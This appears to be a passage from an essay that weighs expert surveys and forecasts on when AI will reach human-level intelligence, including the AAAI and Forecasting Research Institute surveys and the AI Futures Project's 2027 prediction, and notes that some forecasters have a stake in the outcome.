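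Some of the forecasts have already failed. In 2016 the typical respondent expected machines to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian students. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. Simon's predictions in the 1950s and 1960s were too optimistic, so experts aren't consistently too cautious or too bold.

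Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, so someone who expects AGI within ten years could agree with the majority. Hassabis came close to this position at Davos in January 2026, when he said that current systems were nowhere near AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, but gave AGI an even chance of arriving within the decade. At the same meeting, LeCun, who was building an alternative that learns from video, ruled out language models as a route to human-level intelligence. Companies have also changed how they train and run their models since the survey, so "current approaches" no longer means quite the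 same thing.

More recent forecasts put more weight on the next few years. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of more than 300 experts about AI in 2030. On average they gave a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

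The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, went much further in November 2026. Everyone who wrote its update expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress a lot. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Beating top experts is a much higher standard than matching the median adult.

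Few surveys directly address whether human-level AI is possible. Müller and Bostrom's came closest, because respondents could answer "never". Only 4% said the chance of achieving it would never reach 50%, and about 17% said it would never reach 90%. Many respondents came from conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they weren't representative of researchers in general. Even in a representative survey, majority opinion wouldn't determine whether a proof of impossibility is valid, which anyone can check by following its steps.

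Expert opinion is more useful on whether known methods will work, because some experts have evidence that outsiders don't, such as results from unreleased models. But those experts also tend to have the most at stake. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells AI models, predicted at Davos that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. LeCun has founded a company that depends on language models being the wrong approach. The AI Futures Project at least says that its forecast rests mainly on its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If that estimate is wrong, the forecast loses most of its support, even if many experts agree with it.
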